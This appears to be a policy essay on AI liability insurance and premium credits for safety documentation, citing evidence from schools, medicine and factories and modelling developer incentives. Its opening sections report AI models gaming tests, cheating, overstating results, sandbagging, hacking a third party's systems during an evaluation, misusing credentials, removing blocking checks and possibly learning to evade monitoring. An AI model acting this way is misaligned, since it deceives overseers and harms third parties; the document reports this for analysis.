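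On peralice's own benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, while the next most honest model, Opus 5.5, cheated about 30%. But on an ordinary programming task with flaws in its scoring, Fable 5.2 exploited the flaws, and it seemed to lie and overstate its results about as often as Opus 5.5. An insurer that compared only the benchmark scores would have given Fable 5.2 the bigger discount. The experiments took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

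Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November 2026 study by two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations during real use of OpenAI's programming tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

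The models often guessed what the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded only 23% of the time, perhaps because it took the warning for a trick. The researchers caution that they could only roughly match the test to real situations.

According to Kumari's summary in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report warns that a model could deliberately do badly on a dangerous-capability test, either because a person told it to or by its own choice. The developer would then publish a misleadingly reassuring result in good faith.

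Evaluation awareness can inflate safety scores, but the effect varies between models and sometimes reverses, so an insurer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which form of awareness was measured.

### Three results for one model

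A model can also cheat on a test. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon of ten hours means that the model completes about half of the software tasks that would take a skilled person ten hours. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

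| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR can measure reliably |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Testing on more tasks would narrow the wide intervals, but it wouldn't settle which row to use. If an insurer charged more for more capable models, as Weil proposes, OpenAI's premium would depend heavily on this choice. The cheating itself may matter more to an insurer than any of the three figures, because a model that breaks the rules of a test may also break a customer's rules.

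METR found it reassuring that the faults were so visible. OpenAI had monitored its internal use of the model, shared incidents with METR, and avoided training the model to hide misbehaviour in its written reasoning. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would probably detect worse tendencies too. METR added that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because those models could have learned to evade detection.

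An insurer that gave developers a credit for reporting few faults would reward the wrong behavior, because the quickest way to earn the credit would be to monitor less, report less, or train the model until its reasoning looked innocent. METR says ordinary testing before release can't establish whether a model has become safer or just better at avoiding detection, since telling the difference requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

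METR's report also had to pass a review by OpenAI's communications and legal teams. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An insurer reading such a report would want to know who had the power to block it.

### Tests that cause losses

Gathering evidence about safety can itself cause damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a cybersecurity evaluation. Kumari reports that, according to OpenAI, the models became focused on solving the evaluation and tried to get information about it. An insurer might offer a credit for running such evaluations, but this one led to the kind of third-party loss that liability insurance exists to cover.

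In the insurance model, such accidents reduce the harm that a unit of evaluations prevents. For the developer whose two kinds of work were weak substitutes (g = 0.2), the credit helped because each extra unit of evaluations prevented 1 unit of harm and displaced hard-to-verify work that would have prevented only 0.6. If accidents during testing cause 0.5 units of harm per unit of evaluations, each extra unit prevents a net 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 lost, so the same credit increases harm.

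The figure of 0.5 is invented, and a developer can lower the real figure by properly isolating its tests. But isolation costs money, and a credit based only on the number of evaluations published gives the developer no extra reason to pay for it.

### Faults that imperfect tests still find

Evaluations are still useful. OpenAI's tests showed that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, and the company shelved the release. Infobae reports that OpenAI also uses auditing agents, AI systems that search other models for faults. These agents found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records without telling the user. Any of these behaviors could lead to an insurance claim, and a developer that finds them early can fix them.

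Some benchmarks that measure similar risks also agree with each other. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests when users try to trick them. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, the correlation was +0.72 across 19 models. That estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 0.17 to 0.97, and both benchmarks measure willingness to help with harm. Still, an insurer worried about that risk would have some reason to trust either one.

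There is weaker evidence that scores predict what happens after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites error-prone models that scored about as well as more reliable ones, and a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions in which high-scoring models gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. Certificates and ratings of safety frameworks are further removed from a model's behaviour than test scores, so there is little reason to assume they predict incidents better.

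Insurers with many customers can also use claims to correct a bad measure. The insurer in the earlier example expected a 1.4% loss rate among developers who published evaluations, when the true rate had become 2%. If it covered 5,000 small companies that sell AI agents, it would expect 70 claims in the first year and get about 100, a gap too large to blame on bad luck. If it covered five frontier developers, it would expect 0.7 claims in ten years and get 1 on average, a gap too small to notice.

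Insurers can learn about risk before any claims are made if developers report near misses. An agent's escape from a test environment, for example, is evidence about containment even if it does no damage. Such events are presumably much more common than large losses. But if reporting them raised a developer's premium, the number of reported near misses would become another measure that developers had reason to manipulate.

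## Evidence from schools, health care and factories

Nobody has yet observed how AI developers respond to premium credits, but economists have studied what teachers, doctors, nursing homes and factory workers do when rewards cover only part of their work. In some settings the unrewarded work suffered, and in others it held steady or improved.

Establishing what would have happened without the reward is the hardest part. If science scores rise by 5% after a school starts rewarding maths results, the reward may still have harmed science teaching, because the scores might otherwise have risen by 8%. If science scores fall, the cause could be a harder science exam.

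### School tests in Chicago and Kenya

In the 1996–97 school year, Chicago attached consequences to a multiple-choice exam in maths and reading. Schools where fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national norm in reading went on probation, and their staff could lose their jobs. Pupils in three grades had to pass it to move up to the next grade. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, compared the results with earlier trends in Chicago and with scores in five other Midwestern cities. Relative to those cities, Chicago's scores rose by about 0.35 standard deviations in maths and 0.25 in reading. A gain of 0.35 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 64th.

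Science and social studies carried no penalties. In the two grades where Jacob could compare all four subjects, maths rose by 0.23 standard deviations, reading by 0.17, science by 0.08 and social studies by 0.05. He takes the gap as a sign that schools moved effort towards the subjects that counted. But science scores still rose, and he compared pupils before and after the policy without estimating how those scores had been changing beforehand, so they might have risen more or less without it.

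Chicago's pupils also took a state exam that played no part in the city's policy, and their scores on it showed no comparable jump. After allowing for earlier trends, Jacob estimates that the policy slightly lowered state exam scores relative to other Illinois cities, although they kept rising in absolute terms. On the city's own maths exam, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills, such as arithmetic, and by 1.7 points on harder skills, such as interpreting data. Teachers seem to have concentrated on the skills the exam tested most, but pupils didn't get worse at the others.

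Some schools manipulated their exam results. Placements in special education, which could keep a weak pupil's score out of the school's results, rose by 14–24% by 1998. Jacob and Levitt estimate that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4–5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year, and that cheating responded strongly to small changes in incentives. Jacob calculates that the increase in cheating explains very little of the rise in scores.

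*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) had a firmer basis for comparison because schools were selected at random. A Dutch charity picked 50 of 100 schools in western Kenya and offered their teachers prizes for good results in district exams. The prizes, such as a suit or a tea set, were worth 21–43% of a month's salary. To stop teachers from keeping weak pupils away, the charity gave a very low score to any pupil who missed the exam.

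By the second year, schools that could win prizes scored 0.22 standard deviations higher than the other schools on the formula that decided the winners. About two-thirds of that gain came from persuading more pupils to sit the exam. The pupils who sat it scored about 0.14 higher than those in the other schools. On a separate exam that did not count toward the prizes, the difference was −0.02, with a margin of error of roughly ±0.13. The trial therefore showed no clear change in learning that the prizes did not reward, and it was too small to establish that the effects on the two exams differed.

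Teachers came to school no more often than before and set no more homework, but they held more exam-preparation sessions. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, the programme made schools 4.2 percentage points more likely to offer these sessions in the first year and 7.4 points more likely in the second. The teachers had time to add sessions without cutting anything else, since teachers in the schools without prizes were absent about 20% of the time. A safety team that already works long hours would have to drop some of its existing work to take on more.

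Another result from Kenya should worry insurers that rely on questionnaires. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the programme, but their pupils' reports showed no difference in homework from other schools.

### Family doctors in Britain

The best-known evidence of neglect in health care comes from the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which Britain introduced in 2004. It made up to 25% of a general practice's income depend on targets such as measuring the blood pressure of patients with heart disease. In *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 practices in England. They picked 42 activities, 23 of which the scheme rewarded. For each, they extended the trend from the three years up to 2002–03 and compared that projection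 with what doctors actually did.

| Activities | Number | Compared with trend after one year | Compared with trend after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded measurements | 17 | +14.5 points | +3.9 points |
| Rewarded prescribing | 6 | +4.3 points | +2.9 points |
| Unrewarded measurements | 9 | +0.3 points | −5.6 points |
| Unrewarded prescribing | 10 | −0.9 points | −1.7 points |

Each point is 1% of eligible patients. In the first year, neither figure for unrewarded work differed significantly from zero, so a one-year study would have reported no neglect. By the third year, both figures were significantly negative, although doctors were still doing more of the unrewarded work than before the scheme began.

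The reliability of the −5.6 figure depends on the trend. In 2000–01, 25% of patients with high blood pressure had a blood sugar test on record, and two years later 46% did. The trend implied 91% by 2006–07, but the actual figure was 78%. Such fast growth was likely to slow as practices ran out of patients who were easy to test. Doran and colleagues used a statistical method that reduces this problem, but six of the 23 rewarded activities also finished significantly below trend, and doctors had no financial reason to neglect those.

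As a check, Doran and colleagues used the first two years of data to predict the third, and the predictions were close. But that was a one-year forecast, and the main result depends on a four-year forecast. The scheme also started everywhere at once, so there were no practices outside it for comparison. Some neglect seems likely, but it may well have been smaller than 5.6 points.

A critic suggested that the scheme had rewarded what doctors already considered important. In *sad fact widely known*, Doran (2011) replied that the four activities doctors performed most reliably in 2002–03 never entered the scheme. He added that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if doctors had changed their priorities just as the payments began. His reply doesn't address the possibility that growth was slowing anyway.

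Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. For a typical rewarded activity, performance was 6.1 points above trend after one year but only 0.7 points above it after three. For activities the scheme never rewarded, the figures were 0.0 and −1.9. All 19 of the unrewarded activities come from a single paper, apparently that of Doran and colleagues, so the review probably doesn't independently confirm the earlier result. Two decades of research on this scheme, one of the largest of its kind in the world, have produced only one usable set of figures on the activities it didn't reward.

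Performance on rewarded activities fell when the payments stopped. Ho and colleagues found that it was typically 10.7 points below trend one year after an activity left the scheme and 12.8 points below after three years. Similarly, *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks*, a study of patients with serious mental illness, found immediate changes in weight, cholesterol and alcohol checks when the scheme dropped them and again when it restored them. Doctors evidently responded to the payments, but some of the change may have been in record-keeping. Five of the six largest first-year gains that Doran and colleagues measured were for recording whether a patient smoked, and some doctors may already have been asking without writing down the answer.

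If each of the 42 activities counts equally, the third-year figures add up to about 84 points gained on rewarded work and 67 lost on the rest. Patients may still have lost more than they gained, because the sample leaves out most of what doctors do and a missed blood test may matter more than an unrecorded smoking habit. The scheme's designers also did not reliably pay more for activities that mattered more. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* compared the payments for 28 activities with published estimates of the lives and years of healthy life each could save, and found no relationship. Insurers, who know less about which AI safety measures work than doctors know about flu vaccines, could easily make the same mistake.

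### Nursing homes and factories

In 2002, the US government began publishing comparable scores for nursing homes on some aspects of care, such as how many residents needed help with daily activities. In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, Lu (2012) found that care improved on the published aspects and got worse on the others. She found no evidence that homes had cut the resources they put into quality, so they seem to have moved effort from the unpublished aspects to the published ones. Critics of premium credits expect AI developers to shift their effort in the same way.

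The government did not pay nursing homes for good scores. The reward came from families choosing where to go, and Lu found that demand did become sensitive to the published scores. In the insurance model, customers who ask for evaluations have the same effect as a premium credit. The nursing homes are an example of customers alone causing effort to shift toward what is measured.

Lu could measure the neglected care because inspectors also check each home on about 190 points, most of which the new scores left out. The inspection findings were public but hard for families to compare. Publication of the scores began in six states before it spread to the rest, so she could compare homes in those states with homes elsewhere, and also compare published aspects of care with unpublished ones. Homes couldn't opt out, so the results don't merely reflect which homes volunteered.

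In a companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, Lu asks whether a charitable mission keeps homes from neglecting unrewarded work. Using inspections of 5,434 homes, she found that nonprofit homes shifted towards the published aspects of care as much as profit-making ones did. Nonprofits that relied more on donations were more likely to get worse on the unpublished aspects. She warns against concluding that care became worse overall, because the shift may have been a good use of limited staff if the published aspects mattered most to residents' health.

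The clearest experiment took place in Chinese factories, where Hong, Hossain and colleagues, in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, followed 126 workers who could earn a bonus for each extra piece they made but nothing for quality. The workers produced more, and quality fell. The drop in quality is easier to attribute to the reward here than in the British or Chicago studies, because the researchers introduced the bonus themselves. But a worker who speeds up has to take less care over each piece and can't hire someone to make up for it, whereas an AI developer with enough time and money can run more evaluations and keep its interpretability team as it was.

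### When nothing much happened

In *Can You Get What You Pay For?* (2010), Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal compared American physician groups that could earn bonuses for good scores on certain measures of care with groups that had no such bonuses. They looked at both rewarded and unrewarded care, and found neither a major improvement in quality nor any notable disruption. The bonuses may have been too small a part of the groups' income to change how doctors worked.

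A weak premium credit might turn out the same way, with the insurer giving a discount for work that would have happened anyway.

### Who joins a safety programme

The British scheme covered nearly all doctors, and the American one nearly all nursing homes, whether or not they were careful. Developers, however, can choose whether to claim a premium credit for adopting a framework. An insurer that compares developers with and without the credit could therefore mistake existing differences between the two groups for changes caused by the credit.

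Suppose the companies that join an environmental programme release an average of 120 tonnes of toxic waste a year before it starts, and the companies that stay out release 80. Five years later the figures are 105 and 60. The members now release 45 tonnes more than the non-members, but 40 tonnes of that gap existed at the start because the heavier polluters joined. Only the other 5 tonnes could be an effect of membership, and they might have another cause.

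Responsible Care, a programme of the main American chemical manufacturers' association, required members to adopt codes of good practice but did not punish those that fell short. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), found that members polluted more than comparable non-members and improved more slowly. An insurer that gave a discount for membership would have rewarded the dirtier companies, with no sign that joining made them cleaner.

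That isn't evidence of diversion, because nobody knows whether the members spent money on codes and paperwork that they would otherwise have spent on cleaner plants. They may have joined to improve their reputation and changed little.

### Comparing the results

| Setting | Reward | What the tasks shared | Visibility of the neglected work | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago schools | Avoiding probation and dismissals | The school day | High: other exams | Rose, but less than rewarded subjects |
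| Kenyan schools | Prizes worth 2–4% of a year's pay | Teachers' time, with plenty to spare | High: a separate exam | No clear change |
| British general practices | Up to 25% of income | Appointments and staff time | Medium: patient records | 1.7 to 5.6 points below trend after three years |
| US nursing homes | More customers | Staff time | Medium: inspection findings that families found hard to compare | Got worse |
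| Chinese factories | A bonus for each extra piece | Each worker's time and attention | High: checks of finished pieces | Got worse |
| US physician groups | Bonuses for measured care | Doctors' time | Medium: performance data | No notable change |

Unrewarded work got worse in two of the six settings and fell behind its earlier trend in a third. That proportion may overstate how often rewards divert effort from other work, because economists tend to study places where they expect to find this.

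The size of the reward doesn't explain well how much people neglected unrewarded work. British doctors had a quarter of their income at stake and let unrewarded work slip by a few points at most, while nursing homes had no direct payment at stake and still neglected care that wasn't publicly reported. Spare time seems to matter more, since the factory workers had none and the Kenyan teachers had a lot.

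The effects also took time to appear. British doctors showed no overall neglect until after the first year, Kenyan teachers responded more strongly in their second year, and Chicago's gains in the tested subjects grew over several years. If AI developers behave similarly, an insurer that reviews a new credit after twelve months will probably see its benefits before the neglect it causes.

### What carries over to AI developers

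The evidence is fairly good that companies as well as individuals shift effort towards what others measure, and that they can do so without reducing their total spending on quality. It is much weaker on how strongly a frontier developer would respond.

**Professional motivation.** AI safety researchers often care about their work for its own sake, but so do many doctors and charities, and that didn't prevent the shift in Britain or in nonprofit nursing homes, though it may have limited it. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) reports that when health officials in one part of east London let practices leave the national scheme for a local one that promoted more holistic care, 29 of 36 did so. The practices lost no money by switching, so their choice doesn't show what doctors would have given up to practise as they thought best. An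 AI safety team may also have less say over its work than a doctor. A family doctor in Britain often owns part of the practice and decides how to spend an appointment, whereas a manager can move an interpretability researcher's colleagues to the evaluations team, however committed the researcher is.

The Kenyan researchers studied 100 schools and still could not tell whether the prizes affected the two exams differently. A statistical study of premium credits across five frontier developers would have almost no chance of detecting even severe neglect. Investigators would have to rely on staffing records and employees' accounts, and they would need to check those accounts against other evidence, as the Kenyan teachers' claims about homework show.

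Pupils sit exams every year, inspectors visit nursing homes about as often, and a factory can find a badly made part the day it is made. People can therefore notice neglect and change the reward. Large AI losses are too rare to give that kind of warning.

The neglected work in all six settings also left records that researchers could use. Doran and colleagues could count missing blood tests only because practices recorded the tests they did. Nobody can count the conversations a doctor didn't have, or the worrying results a safety team didn't follow up. People may neglect work that leaves no record even more readily, since no one can catch them, in which case these studies understate the problem. The studies can't show whether this happens, because they could measure only work that left records.

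**Fast-changing tasks.** To compare care fairly over seven years, Doran and colleagues started with 428 possible measures and kept 42. They dropped any for which the medical evidence or the method of recording had changed substantially. Few AI safety tasks would meet that standard for even two years. A developer might also give its interpretability team different work because its models had changed, and a researcher looking only at the dates could attribute the change in work to a premium credit introduced the same year.

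Rapid change might also weaken the response to a credit. Kenyan teachers needed a year to learn how the prizes worked, and an insurer's list of rewarded items may change before an AI developer's staff have learned to exploit it. However, if the list changes every year, a developer can produce new documents in time more easily than it can build a research team or complete research that takes five years to yield any results.

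## How large the effect on AI developers could be

The effect of a premium credit on an AI developer depends on how much the credit is worth, which depends on the premium. Few prices for AI insurance are public, so any calculation has to combine the few reported figures with many assumptions.

### Three possible credits

Technology errors-and-omissions insurance pays when a company's product or service fails and costs its customers money. According to Trout, it typically costs 0.3–3% of the policy limit a year, and cyber insurance typically costs 0.05–0.5%, though cyber insurers occasionally charge ten times as much for a very large and complicated risk. He gives no source for these ranges. His conversations with insurers suggest that frontier developers would pay about 6–10% of the limit for up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover if a law required them to buy it. He expects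 that insurers wouldn't offer much more than $500 million of this cover without further government intervention.

The table assumes a 20% discount, which is a guess. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers take up to 25% off for excellent security.

| Policyholder | Policy limit | Premium rate | Premium | Credit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vendor of AI agents | $10m | 0.3–3% | $30,000–300,000 | $6,000–60,000 |
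| Frontier developer, voluntary cover | $300m | 6–10% | $18m–30m | $3.6m–6m |
| Frontier developer, compulsory cover | $2bn | 10% | $200m | $40m |

The vendor's limit is invented. The $300 million matches the cover OpenAI reportedly has, but Trout's rates are for a different kind of policy and may be far from what OpenAI pays. The $2 billion is the limit he suggests for legally required cover, and the 10% rate is an assumption. He thinks a mutual owned by the developers would charge them substantially less than other insurers would, because it would return any surplus to its owners.

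These sums are small for a frontier developer. OpenAI projected revenue of $13 billion for 2025, and its revenue has grown a lot since. A credit of $6 million is less than 0.05% of that projection, and $40 million is about 0.3%. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, $40 million would be 8% of revenue.

The cost of earning the credit, which is mostly staff, is a better guide than revenue to whether a company will respond. Even a very rich company would do a week's paperwork to save $6 million. If a safety researcher costs $1 million a year, including pay and computing, the voluntary policy's credit would pay for about four to six researchers for a year, and the compulsory policy's credit would pay for 40. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, the small vendor's credit would pay for between a week and a half and 16 weeks of the engineer's time. Both staff costs are assumptions.

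### A ceiling on the extra harm

If a developer cares only about money, we can put an upper bound on the harm a credit could cause without knowing what the developer's research achieves. Let *H* be the expected annual harm, *s* the share of it that the developer bears, *C* the cost of its safety work, and *R* the rewards it gets for documents. The developer tries to minimize *sH* + *C* − *R*.

Suppose the insurer introduces a credit and the developer switches from plan 0 to plan 1. It makes the switch only if plan 1 costs it no more than plan 0 would now:

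sH₁ + C₁ − R₁ ≤ sH₀ + C₀ − R₀

Rearranging gives a limit on the extra harm:

H₁ − H₀ ≤ ((R₁ − R₀) − (C₁ − C₀)) ÷ s

The extra harm can't exceed the developer's net gain (the added rewards minus any added cost of the work) divided by the share of the harm it bears. If the developer gains $40 million a year in rewards, its costs don't change and it bears 10% of the harm, the limit is $400 million a year. If the extra harm were larger, the developer's share would exceed $40 million, so it would decline the credit.

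That figure is a ceiling, and the same credit might cause no extra harm or even prevent some. The ceiling rises if the switch saves money. If the developer can earn the credit only by dropping a $25 million research project, and does so, the ceiling is $65 million divided by 10%, or $650 million. Because the developer acts on the harm it expects, the ceiling also doubles if it expects only half the true harm.

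### The developer's share of different losses

The ceiling depends heavily on the retained share, which varies with the size of the loss. For example, a developer might have $100 billion in assets and a $2 billion policy with no deductible. The losses and their probabilities are invented, except that $20 billion is roughly the most Trout thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company.

| Loss | Chance in a year | Expected harm | Expected cost to the developer | Retained share |
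|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5bn | 4% | $60m | $0 | 0% |
| $20bn | 1% | $200m | $180m | 90% |
| $2tn | 0.02% | $400m | $20m | 5% |

The insurer pays for the smallest of the three losses, and the developer pays for most of the middle one. In the largest, the developer loses everything it has, but the victims still bear nearly all the harm.

The developer bears about 30% of the expected harm overall, but the ceiling on added harm depends on its share of the harm that the neglected work would have prevented. A $40 million credit can add at most $44 million of expected harm if that work prevents $20 billion losses, and at most $800 million if it prevents $2 trillion losses.

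An insurer would lose money on a $40 million credit unless the documents reduced its expected claims, or its uncertainty about them, by about as much. If it has judged the claims correctly, harm within the policy limit falls, so total harm can rise only if the developer becomes more likely to cause losses far above the limit. The insurer would barely notice such a change, because doubling the chance of the $2 trillion loss would add $400 million to expected harm but only $400,000 to its expected claims.

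The critics' case is therefore strongest for research that guards against the most extreme outcomes. But a developer that bears only 5% of such harm has little financial reason to fund that research. A researcher who costs $1 million a year would have to prevent $20 million of expected harm a year for the developer to break even. If developers fund such work anyway, their reasons are probably not mainly financial, so assuming that they care only about money is a poor way to predict how they would respond to a credit.

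### Ten researchers

A more detailed example shows what a developer might do below the ceiling. A frontier developer has the compulsory $2 billion policy and has fixed the size of its safety team for the year. Producing the documents for the credit would take ten people working full time. A researcher prevents $12 million of expected harm a year by working on interpretability, or $3 million by working on evaluations, and the company bears 10% of the harm.

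Moving ten people from interpretability to evaluations raises expected harm by $90 million. The company bears $9 million of that and gains $40 million, so it moves them. The increase in harm is less than a quarter of the $400 million ceiling. It would reach the ceiling only if each researcher prevented $43 million of harm by doing interpretability, and the company would then break even by moving them.

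With the voluntary $300 million policy, the credit is at most $6 million. That is less than the $9 million the company would lose by moving the researchers, so it leaves them where they are. If the documents took only five people, moving them would cost the company $4.5 million, and a $6 million credit would be enough to justify the move. Expected harm would then rise by $45 million.

If the company with the compulsory policy can hire as many people as it likes at $1 million each, it will hire ten new evaluators instead of moving its interpretability researchers. The evaluators cost $10 million but reduce the company's share of the harm by $3 million, so the net cost is $7 million, compared with the $9 million it would lose by moving the researchers. Expected harm then falls by $30 million instead of rising by $90 million.

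The option to hire also lowers the maximum harm. A company that moves ten researchers instead of hiring ten more saves $10 million in staff costs. If it bears 10% of the harm, it would move them only if doing so caused at most $100 million more harm than hiring. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the credit.

### The supply of safety experts

In the example, the company stops hiring and starts moving its own researchers once a new hire costs more than $1.2 million. That cost may well rise as laws create more demand for the same people. Illinois will require audits of frontier developers starting in 2028, which leaves roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Auditors must have experience employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models. California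 is also setting up working groups on AI assessment standards that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

Auditors and developers may therefore compete for the same few people just as insurers start to reward documentation. Higher pay would attract others into the field, but someone who starts training in 2027 won't be an experienced safety researcher in 2028.

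### When there is no cover without a certificate

The small vendor's credit is worth at most $60,000. If the vendor needs a certificate to get insurance, and needs insurance to win a contract like the $3 million one in the earlier example, the certificate is worth 50 times as much. This raises the ceiling from $600,000 to $30 million if the vendor bears 10% of the harm, although a small vendor's product may not be able to cause that much damage.

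Trout suggests that insurers who can't price a company's technical risk could set such conditions, for example by requiring certain defences against prompt injection. If the law also required frontier developers to carry insurance, an insurer could stop a developer from operating by refusing to cover it. The developer would then meet almost any condition, and how much it neglected safety work that the insurer can't verify would depend on how many people were needed to meet the conditions. If meeting them took 30 researchers instead of ten, and the developer couldn't hire more, expected harm would rise by $270 million.

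### Laws that reward the same documents

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 2028 they must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. It chooses the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

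The framework must cover ten subjects, including the security of model weights and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The list does not include interpretability by name. A developer could promise interpretability research in its framework, and the auditor would then check whether it had kept the promise. But that check gives the developer a reason to promise only work it can easily complete.

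Once these rules apply, an insurer that gives a credit for publishing a framework or undergoing an annual audit will be paying large developers for what Illinois already requires, so the credit will not change how they use their staff. If their interpretability researchers spend their time preparing for audits, it will be because of the law.

Connecticut's pilot programme is voluntary. *Public Act No. 26-15* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) limits it to five verifiers and ends it in June 2030. A developer can use the verification as evidence only in private lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, and only for the risks that the state approved the verifier to assess. The developer can't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. It also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier about something important, or failed to make a correction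 the verifier required.

Weil wrote in July 2026 that California's SB 813, which would have shielded certified developers from liability, had failed that session. But the governor signed SB 813 on 9 September. The accounts conflict because legislators had rewritten the bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes an earlier version under which a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. The enacted law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, contains no such presumption. It makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, and it doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, also describes the scheme as voluntary.

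Even weak legal protection could increase premium credits. Suppose a developer expects to owe $50 million a year in damages and its insurer pays 90% of them. If a certificate leads courts to award 5% less on average, total payments fall by $2.5 million, of which the insurer saves $2.25 million. The insurer could pass that saving on as a credit even though the certificate has prevented no harm and victims receive less. A legal presumption that cut awards by 40% would reduce total payments by $20 million, so removing it from the California bill also removed a much stronger reward for certificates.

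Weil expects proposals like the earlier California bill to return. He also describes the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced in the US House in July and would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. If Congress passed it, credits for verification would again mostly pay developers for obeying the law.

Customers can make a credit irrelevant in the same way. In the example with a fixed team, ten researchers move once the rewards for documents exceed $9 million. If customers pay an extra $34 million for the same documents, the researchers move with or without the credit. A $6 million credit changes the decision only if the other rewards total between $3 million and $9 million.

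### Reputation, self-insurance and staff

Harm can cost a developer money through lost business as well as liability. If a developer bears 10% of harm through liability and loses another $10 in business for every $100 of harm, it effectively bears 20%. The ceiling for the $40 million credit then falls from $400 million to $200 million.

Concern for reputation probably gives developers the most reason to prevent faults that harm their own customers, because those customers can go elsewhere. Weil argues that customers put much less pressure on developers when strangers bear the risk, as when a rogue model attacks another company's computers. Trout adds that one serious accident could damage the whole industry's reputation, as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island damaged nuclear power's. More careful rivals would then share the damage with the developer that caused it.

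A developer might also avoid the insurance market. Trout expects that the largest companies would insure through captives, which are insurers they own, if a law let them meet the requirement that way. A $40 million credit would then stay within the company. He wants the law to rule this out, so the compulsory case depends on legislators both requiring insurance and barring the use of captives to meet the requirement. Where cover is voluntary, no law yet requires a frontier developer to buy it, so one that thinks $30 million is too much can go without.

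How staff react could matter more for small credits than for large ones. Suppose a company had to move five researchers to earn the $6 million credit, at a cost of $4.5 million. If one of them resigned in protest and cost $3 million to replace, the total cost would rise to $7.5 million, which is more than the credit. For the $40 million credit, moving ten researchers would cost $9 million, and three such resignations would raise that to $18 million, which is still less than half the credit.

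A credit may also never influence the people who assign researchers to projects. In a large company, the finance department usually buys the insurance. The premium can fall without changing the safety team's work unless finance tells the head of safety how much the documents save or gives the team some of the savings.

### Which assumptions decide the result

The table returns to the example with ten researchers and a $40 million credit, changing one assumption at a time. The team size is fixed in every row except the one about hiring.

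| Assumption changed | What the developer does | Change in expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moves ten researchers | +$90m |
| The discount is 5%, not 20% | Moves ten | +$90m |
| The premium is 3% of the limit, not 10% | Moves ten | +$90m |
| The developer bears 50% of the harm, not 10% | Gives up the credit | None |
| The documents take 30 people, not ten | Moves 30 | +$270m |
| New staff are available at $1m each | Hires ten | −$30m |
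| Interpretability prevents $40m of harm per researcher, not $12m | Moves ten | +$370m |
| Interpretability prevents $2m of harm per researcher | Moves ten | −$10m |

The result for the compulsory policy depends little on the assumed 20% discount, because any discount above $9 million, or 4.5% of the premium, moves all ten researchers in this example. For the voluntary policy, moving ten people would take a discount of 30–50% of the premium, which is more than even the best cyber customers get.

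Whether harm goes up or down depends on hiring and the value of interpretability research. People can assess hiring from how long developers' vacancies stay open and how much developers pay to fill them, but the value of the research is much harder to establish.

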